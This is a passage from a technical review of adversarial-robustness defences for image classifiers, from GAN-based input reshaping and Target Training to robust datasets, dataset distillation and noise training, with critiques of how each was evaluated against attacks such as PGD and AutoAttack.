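However, it is only a drawing, and Lindqvist and colleagues did not measure any gaps. It also doesn't easily explain why adversarial examples are so common. In the Minimax experiments, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled an undefended network on more than 99% of MNIST test digits. Test digits come from the same distribution as training digits, so few of them should fall near a pocket that the training set happened to miss, yet the pockets would have to lie next to almost every image. The empty space outside the manifold, which contains no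 examples of any class, could plausibly lie that close, but the drawing puts the gap inside the manifold and on one side of the boundary. In the experiments on letters and circles, attacks left the manifold almost at a right angle, which also suggests that the space outside matters more than holes within.

If gaps cause the weakness, more training data should reduce it. But Lindqvist (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Decision Trees and a Symmetry Defense*, reports that extra training samples can lower the measured robustness of gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. This is only weak evidence against the gap explanation, because Lindqvist attributes the result partly to a flaw in the standard definition of robustness for such trees.

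### Doubled labels

AutoGAN and Minimax both consist of a generator $G$, which is an autoencoder, and a discriminator $D$, which also serves as the classifier. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator labels each image as real or fake (generated). Here, for a problem with $K$ classes, it has $2K$ labels, a real one and a fake one for each class. For MNIST, the 20 labels are Real-0, Fake-0, Real-1, Fake-1 and so on.

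At test time the defence works as follows:

1. Pass the input $\mathbf{x}$ through the generator, whether or not anyone has attacked it.
2. Pass the result $G(\mathbf{x})$ to the discriminator, which gives $2K$ probabilities.
3. Add the real and fake probabilities for each class, and choose the class with the largest sum.

If labels 0 to $K-1$ are the real ones and $K$ to $2K-1$ the fake ones, the probability of class $k$ is

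$$p(k \mid \mathbf{x}) = D_k\big(G(\mathbf{x})\big) + D_{k+K}\big(G(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

The sum is needed because every test image has been through the generator and might count as fake, while the defender only wants to know which digit it shows.

Lindqvist and Izmailov print the loss for ten classes as

$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{9} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}(x)|y_i}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \sum_{i=10}^{19} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}(x)|y_i}\big[1 - \log D(G(x))\big]$$

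The first sum runs over the real labels and rewards the discriminator for recognising natural images as real. The second runs over the fake labels and covers images that have passed through the generator. An ordinary GAN uses $\log(1 - D(G(x)))$ in the second sum, so the printed formula probably has the 1 outside the logarithm by mistake. As printed, the 1 is a constant with no effect on training, and the remaining term, $-\log D(G(x))$, grows without limit as $D(G(x))$ approaches zero. The formula also does not specify which of the discriminator's 20 outputs $D$ stands for.

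AutoGAN's description is clearer on this point. Its discriminator trains with categorical cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With that loss, a natural image of class $c$ and its generated counterpart would together contribute

$$-\log D_c(\mathbf{x}) - \log D_{c+K}\big(G(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

This is small when the discriminator labels the natural image "real $c$" and the generated one "fake $c$". Minimax probably trained its discriminator in much the same way.

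The design gives the generator two conflicting goals. The real-versus-fake objective rewards it for images that pass as natural, which is also the aim of a preserving defence. A generator that fully met this objective would produce natural images and leave the manifold unchanged. Lindqvist and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and rely on the class labels to reshape the manifold.

### AutoGAN on threes and sevens

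Lindqvist and colleagues tested AutoGAN on only two MNIST digits, three and seven, so the discriminator had four labels. They attacked it with FGSM at budgets from 0.1 to 0.4, with pixel values between 0 and 1. In the best case, AutoGAN classified 89% of attacked digits correctly without training on adversarial examples (their results section gives 87%), compared with 1% for the baseline network. They also added random noise to the digits, and AutoGAN beat an ordinary classifier by up to 49 percentage points.

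The 89% comes from a comparison with an undefended network, which scored 1%. This baseline is called the "FGSM method", meaning adversarial training on FGSM examples, but its training budget here was zero. When both networks trained on adversarial examples, AutoGAN's lead was at most 25 points, and it was largest when the training and test budgets differed. Guessing between the two classes would score about 50%.

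They also chose the result in a way that probably overstates AutoGAN's accuracy. They generated new attacked test images after every 60 batches, measured accuracy during training, and reported the best result within 50 epochs, averaged over three runs. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) A real defender can't use future attacks to decide when to stop training, and GAN training often fluctuates, so the best epoch could be much better than a typical one.

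In their most informative experiment, Lindqvist and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an ordinary classifier, with one label per digit, trained on images that had passed through the generator. Its accuracy under FGSM was 50% at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, 1% at 0.3 and 3% at 0.4. They conclude that the generator and discriminator both help resist attacks, and they consider this an advantage because an attacker would have access only to the discriminator.

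The result is a problem for the argument about the dataset. If the data cause adversarial examples and the generator has repaired the data, an ordinary classifier trained on the repaired data should be robust, but this one did no better than guessing. This may be because the generator returned clean digits almost unchanged, so the new classifier was trained on essentially the original MNIST.

### Minimax on three datasets

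Lindqvist and Izmailov extended the tests to all ten MNIST digits, CIFAR-10, and a 43-class set of German traffic signs. They used FGSM, the $L_2$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the classifier with a linear one and steps towards the nearest boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence setting controls the margin by which the wrong label must outscore the others. The figures below are percentages of attacked images classified correctly.

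| Attack | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, Minimax | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, Minimax | Traffic signs, undefended | Traffic signs, Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.1 | 81.18 | 97.01 | 10.28 | 76.79 | 28.74 | 81.41 |
| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 0 | 0.84 | 98.07 | 8.73 | 73.90 | 1.41 | 93.66 |
| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 40 | 0.79 | 97.50 | 8.82 | 69.73 | 1.56 | 94.54 |
| DeepFool | 1.12 | 98.87 | 8.99 | 76.61 | 1.43 | 94.57 |

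Without an attack, the undefended networks scored 98.93% on MNIST, 83.14% on CIFAR-10 and 96.97% on traffic signs, so Minimax seems to recover most of the accuracy lost to attacks. But some of the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign results come from versions that were also adversarially trained on the type of attack used in the test, so those results don't isolate the effect of reshaping.

Lindqvist and Izmailov also report two MNIST results for FGSM at 0.1, 97.01% in the main results and 98.52% in a comparison with MagNet, and do not explain the difference. The same comparison gives 98.52% at budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, then 86.72% at 0.3. A twentyfold larger budget ought to cause at least a few more errors, so FGSM apparently had no effect below 0.3. The 98.52% may be Minimax's clean accuracy, which they do not report. In this comparison, MagNet scored slightly higher than Minimax against both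 Carlini-Wagner attacks.

The CIFAR-10 figure for FGSM looks implausible as a measure of robustness. The budget of 0.1 is about 25/255, roughly three times the usual 8/255. Yet Minimax's discriminator, a small network with six convolutional layers, scored 76.79%, more than the 71.07% that a much stronger network from 2023 reached at 8/255. A high score against a single-step attack can mean that the step went in a direction that didn't help the attack.

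### Evidence that the manifold changed

The evidence that Minimax reshapes the manifold is visual. In the generator's outputs, backgrounds are blurrier, a bird's feathers lose detail, the white of a horse stands out, and a handwritten 3 loses the small turn at its top left. Lindqvist and Izmailov infer from these changes that the images no longer lie on the original manifold.

They are probably right about that, but it doesn't show that the new manifold is better. Autoencoders commonly blur images, so the blur could come from successfully reshaping the manifold or from a mediocre attempt to preserve the original one. The evidence for AutoGAN is even weaker, because only some attacked digits came out looking new.

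A useful reshaping has to move the classes apart by more than it magnifies an attack. For images $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ of different classes and a perturbation $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ within the budget, one could compare

$$\frac{\|G(\mathbf{a}) - G(\mathbf{b})\|}{\|G(\mathbf{a}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) - G(\mathbf{a})\|} \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{\|\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}\|}{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|}$$

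for the perturbation that the generator magnifies most. A map that multiplies every distance by five leaves the ratio unchanged and gains nothing. The map in the plane example helped because it stretched $x$, which separates the classes, and left $y$, which the attacker was exploiting, alone. Neither AutoGAN nor Minimax comes with a measurement of this kind.

### Which network the attacks targeted

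Lindqvist and colleagues tested AutoGAN against an attacker who knew only half the defence, as in the tests where MagNet did best. They gave the attack software only the discriminator. It produced images that would fool the discriminator directly, but at test time those images went through the generator first. Lindqvist and colleagues assume that an attacker can reach the discriminator but not the generator, and they give no reason why the generator would be harder to steal or copy.

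Lindqvist and Izmailov describe their attacks in the Minimax tests as "white-box", meaning that the attacker knows the network's weights. They do not specify whether the attacks used the discriminator alone, the discriminator and generator together, or the undefended baseline. The discriminator alone is the most likely target, because they used the same attack software as in the AutoGAN tests for the attacks in the table and renewed their adversarial training examples on the same schedule, every 60 batches.

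The choice of target matters most for DeepFool and for the Carlini-Wagner attack at confidence 0. Both look for the smallest change that fools the target, so the resulting image lies just across the target's decision boundary. If the target is the discriminator alone, almost any alteration by the generator could push the image back. High scores against these attacks would then be weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who takes the generator into account.

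Lindqvist and Izmailov have another argument for why gradient-based attacks should fail. They cite theoretical work on minimax problems, in which one player minimises a quantity that the other maximises, and argue that such a game can lead a network to solutions that plain gradient descent can't reach. They reason that a classifier trained this way could therefore resist attacks that rely on gradients.

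But this runs together two different uses of gradients. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, whereas an attack uses the gradient with respect to the image, so it doesn't matter how the defender found the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for the whole defence is

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J = \left(\frac{\partial G(\mathbf{x})}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{G(\mathbf{x})} J$$

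Both factors are easy to compute, because the generator and discriminator consist of standard layers with usable derivatives. Lindqvist and Izmailov trained both networks with variants of gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates adversarial training as a minimax problem too, and researchers routinely attack adversarially trained networks with gradients.

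The game may still give Minimax a loss that is hard for attackers to climb. *Adversarial robustness through local linearization* describes networks whose loss is so irregular near the training examples that gradient-based attacks work poorly, "even though adversarial examples still exist". In that case, the scores would be high without the images being any safer.

Neither the AutoGAN nor the Minimax experiments include an attack that is explicitly aimed at the whole defence. One would be simple to build. For an image of class $c$, the attacker would use PGD to maximise

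$$-\log\Big(D_c\big(G(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta})\big) + D_{c+K}\big(G(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta})\big)\Big)$$

This accounts for the generator and adds the two labels for the correct class, as the defence does. Carlini and Wagner needed only the first of these steps to defeat APE-GAN.

### What the doubled labels do without a generator

The extra labels may matter as much as the generator. *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (Lindqvist, 2020) keeps Minimax's doubled labels but removes the generator. Its method, Target Training, shows the network every training image twice, once with its ordinary label $c$ and once with a twin label $c + K$. At test time it adds the two probabilities, as Minimax does. For MNIST, the network has the same layers as Minimax's discriminator.

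The two copies are identical, so the network cannot distinguish them and splits the probability between their labels. For one handwritten zero, the split was 0.508 to 0.492. An attack that looks for the nearest image with a different label then finds the twin label almost at once. The attack registers a success, but adding the two probabilities still gives the correct class. Lindqvist intended this, and describes the method as tricking attacks into choosing a label from which the defender can recover the right one.

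The gradient shows why the trick works. Let $z_j$ be the network's raw score for label $j$, before it turns the scores into probabilities $p_j$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for label $c$ is

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J = \sum_j p_j \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} z_j - \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} z_c$$

With $p_c = 0.508$, $p_{c+K} = 0.492$ and almost nothing for the other labels, this becomes

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J \approx 0.492\,\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} z_{c+K} - \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} z_c\big)$$

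The attack is aimed at swapping one label for its twin, and it gets almost no information about how to make the zero look like any other digit.

Without a generator or adversarial examples in training, Target Training scored 85.6% on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini-Wagner attack at confidence 0 and 86.6% under DeepFool. Minimax scored 73.90% and 76.61% under the same two types of attack. On MNIST, Target Training scored 96.3% and 94.9%, slightly below Minimax. A network can therefore get scores like Minimax's without mapping inputs onto a new manifold.

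The results in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) show how fragile this protection is. For attacks such as PGD, which do not minimise the change to the input, Target Training uses adversarial examples in place of the second copies. When PGD targeted the 20 separate outputs on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 76.3%, the same as on clean images. Accuracy was 7.1% in the main test, which appears to have targeted the complete network with the labels already added together.

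Lindqvist attributes the 7.1% to the small size of the network. But a network that differed only in its final layers scored 76.2% against the same attack after ordinary adversarial training. The more likely explanation is that adding the labels removed the decoy. The $L_\infty$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack shows the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 84.2% to 21.3%, slightly below that of the undefended network. Lindqvist presents the attack on the separate outputs as the adaptive one, although the attack is stronger when it includes the layer that adds them.

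This gives a rival explanation for the results of AutoGAN and Minimax. Lindqvist and colleagues found that AutoGAN's defence collapsed when they kept the generator and replaced the doubled labels, but that scores stayed high when they dropped the generator and kept the labels. This suggests that the high scores came mostly from the labels. The explanation fits AutoGAN best, because its generator hardly changed clean digits, so its discriminator received nearly the same image under both labels. Minimax's generator blurred its images, which would have made real and fake easier to tell apart. Even so, for an attack on an image of a horse, a slightly blurred horse is probably a much closer target than a truck. This is an inference from separate experiments, and running the attack on Minimax with the labels added would test it directly.

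Lindqvist instead took Target Training to suggest that adversarial training may also work by steering attacks rather than by filling gaps in the data. Target Training seemed to work even though its copies of the original images fill no gaps. If Lindqvist is right, the gap picture does not explain the success of adversarial training, which was one of the facts it was supposed to explain. However, the argument depends on Target Training being robust, and the 7.1% makes this doubtful.

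### The symmetry defence

Lindqvist's later work moved away from generators and altered manifolds. *Improving classifier robustness* (2025), Lindqvist's doctoral thesis, draws on four earlier papers, two about symmetry, but not on AutoGAN or Minimax.

Lindqvist (2022), in *Symmetry Defense Against CNN Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, observes that image classifiers often label a picture and its mirror image differently, so an attack tuned to one version may fail on the other. If the attacker does not know of the defence, flipping each image before classifying it is enough. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 0% to 73.24%.

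An informed attacker could flip the adversarial image in advance, so the full defence classifies four versions of every input: the original, its mirror image, its negative (in which each pixel value $p$ becomes $1 - p$), and the mirrored negative. The defence accepts a label when two of the four agree. The classifier trains on both photographs and negatives, and its clean accuracy was 78.30%, compared with 77.26% for the undefended network.

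Taking a negative moves a photograph to a place where no natural photographs lie. But it keeps every distance between images the same, so it can't move the classes further apart, as Minimax's generator was meant to. Any protection has to come from irregularities in the classifier. In another of Lindqvist's tests, attacks made on a network trained on photographs mostly failed against a network trained on negatives, which scored 73.83% at 8/255. The two training sets have the same geometry, so this result fits poorly with the idea that adversarial examples transfer because of the data's shape. However, the attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label, and Lindqvist's 2021 experiments had found such targeted attacks much weaker than attacks that accept any wrong label.

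Unlike AutoGAN and Minimax, the symmetry defence was tested against an attack designed with knowledge of how it works. The attack maximised the sum of the classifier's losses on all four versions. At a budget of 16/255, accuracy was 75.55% under this attack and about 65% under ordinary PGD. Lindqvist concludes that the informed attack fails because the classifier's inconsistent outputs mislead it.

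An attacker who knows more should never do worse, because they can still use the ordinary attack. The defence's robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most about 65%, and the informed attack was probably weak. Maximising the sum of the losses could push the four versions towards four different wrong labels, but the defence only makes a mistake when two of them agree on a wrong label. An attack that pushed all four towards a single wrong label would fit the defence's rule better.

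## Reshaping the training data instead of the input

Unlike AutoGAN and Minimax, some reshaping defences alter only the training images. The classifier learns from these images in the ordinary way and receives unmodified inputs at test time. Since there is no extra network, a standard attack on the classifier is an attack on the whole defence. The difficulty is finding a training set that makes a classifier robust without adversarial training.

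### The robustified dataset

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built the best-known robust dataset. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

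$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\, f(\mathbf{x})\,\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\| \le \epsilon} y\, f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta})\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on natural data, but a small perturbation can reverse its prediction. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not. If the training images contained only robust features, ordinary training should therefore produce a robust classifier.

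Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues took them from a network that was already robust:

1. Adversarially train a classifier on CIFAR-10 with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. Let $g(\mathbf{x})$ be the activations in its last layer before the output.
2. For each training image $\mathbf{x}$ with label $c$, pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Alter that second image by 1,000 steps of gradient descent to make its activations match those of $\mathbf{x}$, which means minimising $\|g(\mathbf{x}_r) - g(\mathbf{x})\|_2$.
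4. Store the result, $\mathbf{x}_r$, with the label $c$.

The descent must start from a randomly chosen image. Starting from $\mathbf{x}$ would change nothing, because its activations already match. With an unrelated starting image, any pattern that the robust network does not use comes from a random class, so it carries no information about the label. This assumes that the descent does not change those patterns, which Ilyas and colleagues could not guarantee.

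As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way but took $g$ from a normally trained network. The figures below are robust accuracy (%) on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | $L_2$ budget 0.25 | $L_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary training on the control dataset | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary training on the robustified dataset | 48.20 | 21.85 |
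| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

The control classifier labelled 87.68% of clean test images correctly but had almost no robustness. The benefit therefore depends on which network supplies the features, not just on rebuilding the images. The pattern held when the new classifier had a different architecture from the source network, so the images are unlikely to have merely encoded the source network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset.

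The new classifier was still much less robust than the network that supplied its features. At a budget of 0.25, its accuracy was 77.33% on the rebuilt training images, 62.49% on test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% on the real test images. The first drop is the usual gap between training and test data. The second comes from the difference between rebuilt and natural images, and any defence that alters only the training set may lose accuracy for the same reason.

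### Optimising the images directly

Matching a robust network's activations is an indirect way to get a robust classifier. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, instead search for the altered images $\mathbf{x}'_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}'_n$ that directly minimise the trained classifier's loss under attack:

$$\min_{\mathbf{x}'_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}'_n} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\| \le \epsilon} J\big(\theta', \mathbf{x}_i + \boldsymbol{\delta}_i, c_i\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \mathbf{x}'_i, c_i)$$

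This has three levels: training on the altered images, attacking the result, and choosing the images. An exact solution would require training a network to completion after every small change to the images, so Wu and colleagues replace the complete training with a single step. The altered images start as copies of the originals, and the method repeats the following for each batch:

1. Train on the altered data. Take one gradient step on the altered images, which changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$.
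2. Attack on the original data. Use PGD to find adversarial examples for $\theta'$ within the budget around the original images.
3. Update the altered data. Move the pixel values of the altered images by 0.5/255 in the direction that reduces the loss of $\theta'$ on those adversarial examples.

The labels never change. In step 3, the altered images affect the loss only through the weights that they produced in step 1. Write $J_{\text{adv}}$ for the loss on the adversarial examples, $J'$ for the loss on the altered images, and $\gamma$ for the size of the training step. For a small step,

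$$J_{\text{adv}}(\theta') \approx J_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \gamma\, \nabla_\theta J_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta J'(\theta)$$

The loss falls most when the two gradients point the same way, so step 3 changes the images until ordinary training on them moves the weights much as adversarial training would. Other networks can then train on the finished dataset to similar effect.

Wu and colleagues prove that the objective has the right solution in a simplified case. The first coordinate of the input equals the label $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.97. The other $d$ coordinates are random noise with mean $\mu y$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\mu = 0.04$, each of these weak coordinates predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but their average has a mean of $0.04y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is almost always right. A linear classifier trained on these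 data relies mostly on the weak coordinates and gets more than 99% clean accuracy. An attacker who shifts each weak coordinate by 0.08 can reverse the sign of its mean, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than 0.2%. One optimal robust dataset sets every weak coordinate to 1, so the classifier can learn only from the first coordinate. Its accuracy is then at least $p$, with or without an attack, for any attack budget below 1.

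As the plane example showed, a classifier can still put weight on a coordinate that has been made constant. The proof therefore also requires a training loss that penalises large weights, so the theorem depends on how the classifier is trained as well as on the data.

On CIFAR-10 with an $L_2$ budget of 0.25, the new dataset gave 59.52% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which Wu and colleagues compare with 48.20% for the robustified dataset. The two figures are not directly comparable because Ilyas and colleagues reported the 48.20% under PGD, and AutoAttack would probably have lowered it. However, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier already trained on natural images, which may have helped their method.

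Their $L_\infty$ comparison is fairer because they ran AutoAttack on both. Robust accuracy was 54.74% compared with 36.36% at a budget of 2/255, and 26.79% compared with 14.56% at 4/255. An ordinary classifier scored 6.28% and 0.02% at the same budgets. The comparison is still biased because the released robustified dataset came from a network trained against $L_2$ attacks.

### Datasets that defeat PGD but not AutoAttack

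Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, avoided the inner training loop altogether. They used kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new image from its similarity to each training image. With training images $X'$ and labels $Y'$, the prediction has an exact formula:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = K(\mathbf{x}, X')\, K(X', X')^{-1}\, Y'$$

Here $K$ measures similarity. For $K$, adv-KIP uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how an extremely wide network behaves when it trains with small steps, because images made for this kernel might also work for real networks. The method attacks the predictor on original images with PGD, then adjusts the stored images and labels to reduce the loss.

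In the first results, a small convolutional network trained on 40,000 of these images scored 67.03% on CIFAR-10 under PGD at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, compared with 31.49% for the same network after adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, however, the network trained with adv-KIP scored 0.00%, while the adversarially trained network scored 26.18%.

Tsilivis and colleagues traced the failure to the network's extreme confidence. In the gradient formula that explained Target Training, the terms cancel when the network gives the correct label a probability of almost exactly 1, so PGD has no useful direction. The timing fits this explanation, since accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 epochs, once the training loss had reached zero. AutoAttack includes attacks that do not need gradients, so the cancellation does not stop it. The training images alone hid the gradients here,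 without the random or non-differentiable components that earlier defences had used.

They then rebuilt the robustified dataset with a source network trained against $L_\infty$ attacks. The small network scored 52.91% under PGD at 8/255 and again 0.00% under AutoAttack. Three larger networks scored below 1%. Ilyas and colleagues had tested their own classifier with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and found that its accuracy levelled off at 48.27%, but extra steps help little when the gradient has vanished.

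The original result may still be partly valid. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74, seven times the budget of 0.25 that Ilyas and colleagues used. When Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the released dataset at smaller budgets, 36.36% and 14.56% of images were still classified correctly. The networks and the versions of the dataset differ, but these datasets most likely give some real protection against very small changes and almost none at the usual budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy on Wu and colleagues' own dataset halved between 2/255 and 4/255, the largest budget in their main CIFAR-10 tests.

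### Robust dataset distillation

Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class that are enough to train a useful classifier. Adv-KIP's method comes from this field, although it kept most of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. Later work has tried to make the set both robust and small, which is harder.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2024) first tried the obvious approach of adding adversarial training to an existing method. The method, SRe²L, trains a network on the full dataset and then synthesises images from what the network has learned, and they trained that network adversarially. On ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, with ten synthetic images per class, clean accuracy fell from 42.42% to 12.81%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose from 4.99% to 9.96%.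 Random guessing would score 10%, so the classifier had learned almost nothing and the apparent gain in robustness is meaningless.

Their own method, GUARD, makes the loss flatter around the real images. For a small change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ of $L_2$ length at most $\epsilon$, the loss is approximately bounded by

$$J(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) \lesssim J(\mathbf{x}) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla J(\mathbf{x})\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 \lambda_1(\mathbf{x})$$

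where $\lambda_1$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it bends upwards most sharply. Computing $\lambda_1$ exactly is expensive, so GUARD measures how much the gradient changes over a short distance $h$ along its own direction, $\mathbf{u} = \nabla J(\mathbf{x}) / \|\nabla J(\mathbf{x})\|$, and penalises that:

$$J_R(\mathbf{x}) = J(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla J(\mathbf{x} + h\mathbf{u}) - \nabla J(\mathbf{x})\big\|^2$$

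This needs no inner attack. Each iteration took 0.007 seconds, compared with 2.198 seconds for adversarial training inside distillation.

Xue and colleagues drop the middle term of the bound by assuming that the loss is convex in the image and that its gradient is small near a good solution. Convexity is a strong assumption for a neural network, but they also tried penalising the gradient instead. With ten images per class, this gave at most 16.87% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 19.69% for GUARD.

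With 100 images per class, GUARD's lowest score under any of five attacks at 1/255 was 57.50%, compared with 17.93% for SRe²L. With ten images per class, GUARD did worse than MTT, an older distillation method not designed for robustness, which scored 33.72% under AutoAttack. MTT used a different network, so part of that gap may come from the architecture.

Zhou and colleagues published ROME in 2025. It attacks the synthetic images and adds a loss term that pulls each class's average features on attacked images towards its average on clean ones. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, argue that averages hide the images that matter most. They define an image's robust margin as the smallest lead that the correct label keeps over its closest rival under any allowed change:

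$$m(\mathbf{x}) = \min_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\| \le \epsilon} \Big[ z_c(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) - \max_{k \ne c} z_k(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) \Big]$$

The classifier is robust on an image exactly when this margin is positive. The penalty $\max(0, 1 - m)$ is largest for the image with the smallest margin, so reducing the largest penalty means raising the smallest margin. An average can look good because most images are easy, even if the classifier still fails on the hard ones.

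Their method, C²R, estimates each image's margin with an attack and sorts the images from hardest to easiest before training on them. It also replaces ROME's class averages with a contrastive loss, which pulls an image's features towards those of its attacked copy and of other images in its class, and pushes them away from those of other classes. To save time, it reuses an image's previous attack if that attack still works.

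The argument for prioritising images with the smallest margins isn't quite right, because robust accuracy depends only on how many margins are positive, not on how negative the others are. Suppose three images have margins of −5, −0.1 and 2. Raising the first to −4 improves the worst case but leaves robust accuracy at one in three, while raising the second to 0.1 increases it to two in three. Images with margins just below zero should therefore come first, but sorting by smallest margin puts them behind images whose margins have little chance of becoming positive.

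With ten images per class on CIFAR-10, the sorting alone raised average robust accuracy from 24.81% to 26.73%, the contrastive loss alone to 26.04%, and both together to 28.41%.

Li and colleagues tested C²R with six attacks: FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack, a version of FGSM with momentum, and Jitter, which adds noise to the classifier's scores. They report an average gain of 2.8 points over earlier methods at 2/255. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class, 1% of the original number. D⁴M is a distillation method that uses a diffusion model and has no robustness objective.

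| Method | PGD, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Carlini-Wagner, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D⁴M | 23.08 | 21.77 | 3.50 | 0.08 |
| ROME | 20.90 | 18.99 | 3.10 | 0.10 |
| C²R | 27.04 | 22.49 | 3.56 | 0.17 |

C²R clearly beats ROME at 2/255, but under AutoAttack it is less than one point ahead of a method not designed for robustness. All three fail at 8/255. More images do not obviously solve this, because C²R's accuracy under PGD at 2/255 was slightly higher with ten images per class (29.12%) than with 50. Wu and colleagues did considerably better with 5,000 altered images, reaching 37.69% under AutoAttack, but they used a larger network that had already been trained on natural images.

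### Inflating the manifold with noise

A much simpler way to alter the data is to add random noise to every training image and keep its label. This thickens the natural data manifold, so the training data also covers inputs slightly off it. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested the idea on Squiggles, a synthetic dataset of curves drawn on a 60 by 60 grid. The classifier has to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A program computes the true label, so the supply of correctly labelled images is effectively unlimited, and Kindermans and Staats trained on about 66 million.

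On the SineNet variant, whose curves are sums of random sine waves, the classifier had 98.75% clean accuracy. PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 0.15 reduced this to 12.86%. Training with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08 on every pixel raised accuracy under the same attack to 92.84%. The remaining errors were mostly on difficult curves, where a small change to the curve would add or remove a crossing.

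Kindermans and Staats point out that the noise has a typical length of $0.08 \times 60 = 4.8$, so an attack of length 0.15 lies well inside the inflated manifold. This overstates the coverage, because the noise is spread over 3,600 directions. Its standard deviation along any single direction is 0.08, so an attack of 0.15 is nearly two standard deviations out. Only about 3% of the noisy images lie that far along the attack's direction, but with so many images that was apparently enough.

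The same calculation helps explain why training on noisy images helped Goodfellow and colleagues so little on MNIST. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an FGSM attack moves it $\sqrt{784}\,\epsilon = 28\epsilon$ in one direction. Noise with the same maximum size per pixel typically moves the image no more than about $\epsilon$ in that direction, so the noisy training images were far from the attacked ones.

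It also shows why noise is unlikely to be enough for photographs at the usual budget. To cover an $L_\infty$ attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as well as Kindermans and Staats covered theirs, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.93 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, which would leave very little of the picture. They report that noise training worked much less well for Gilmer and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of their own images and doubled the budget to match, accuracy under attack fell to 88.52%, so the defence weakened slightly as the number of pixels grew.

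### Adversarial training as gap-filling

Tsilivis and colleagues describe adversarial training as a form of data augmentation. On this view, it also reshapes the training set by adding labelled examples where the natural data have none. Adversarial training searches for points that the current classifier gets wrong, whereas adding noise fills the gaps at random.

The plane example shows how much more efficient this is. Let the classifier be $\operatorname{sign}(x + wy)$ with $w = 10$, and allow the attacker an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.11. An FGSM step moves A from $(-1, 0)$ to $(-0.89, 0.11)$, where its score is 0.21 and the classifier mislabels it as B. Adding this point to the training set with the label A requires

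$$-0.89 + 0.11w < 0, \quad \text{so} \quad w < 8.1$$

Suppose training overshoots and $w$ becomes −10. The same attack now moves A to $(-0.89, -0.11)$, and adding this second point requires $w > -8.1$. When $w$ is between −8.1 and 8.1, no change within the budget can flip A's label, so two well-chosen points achieve what would otherwise take many random ones.

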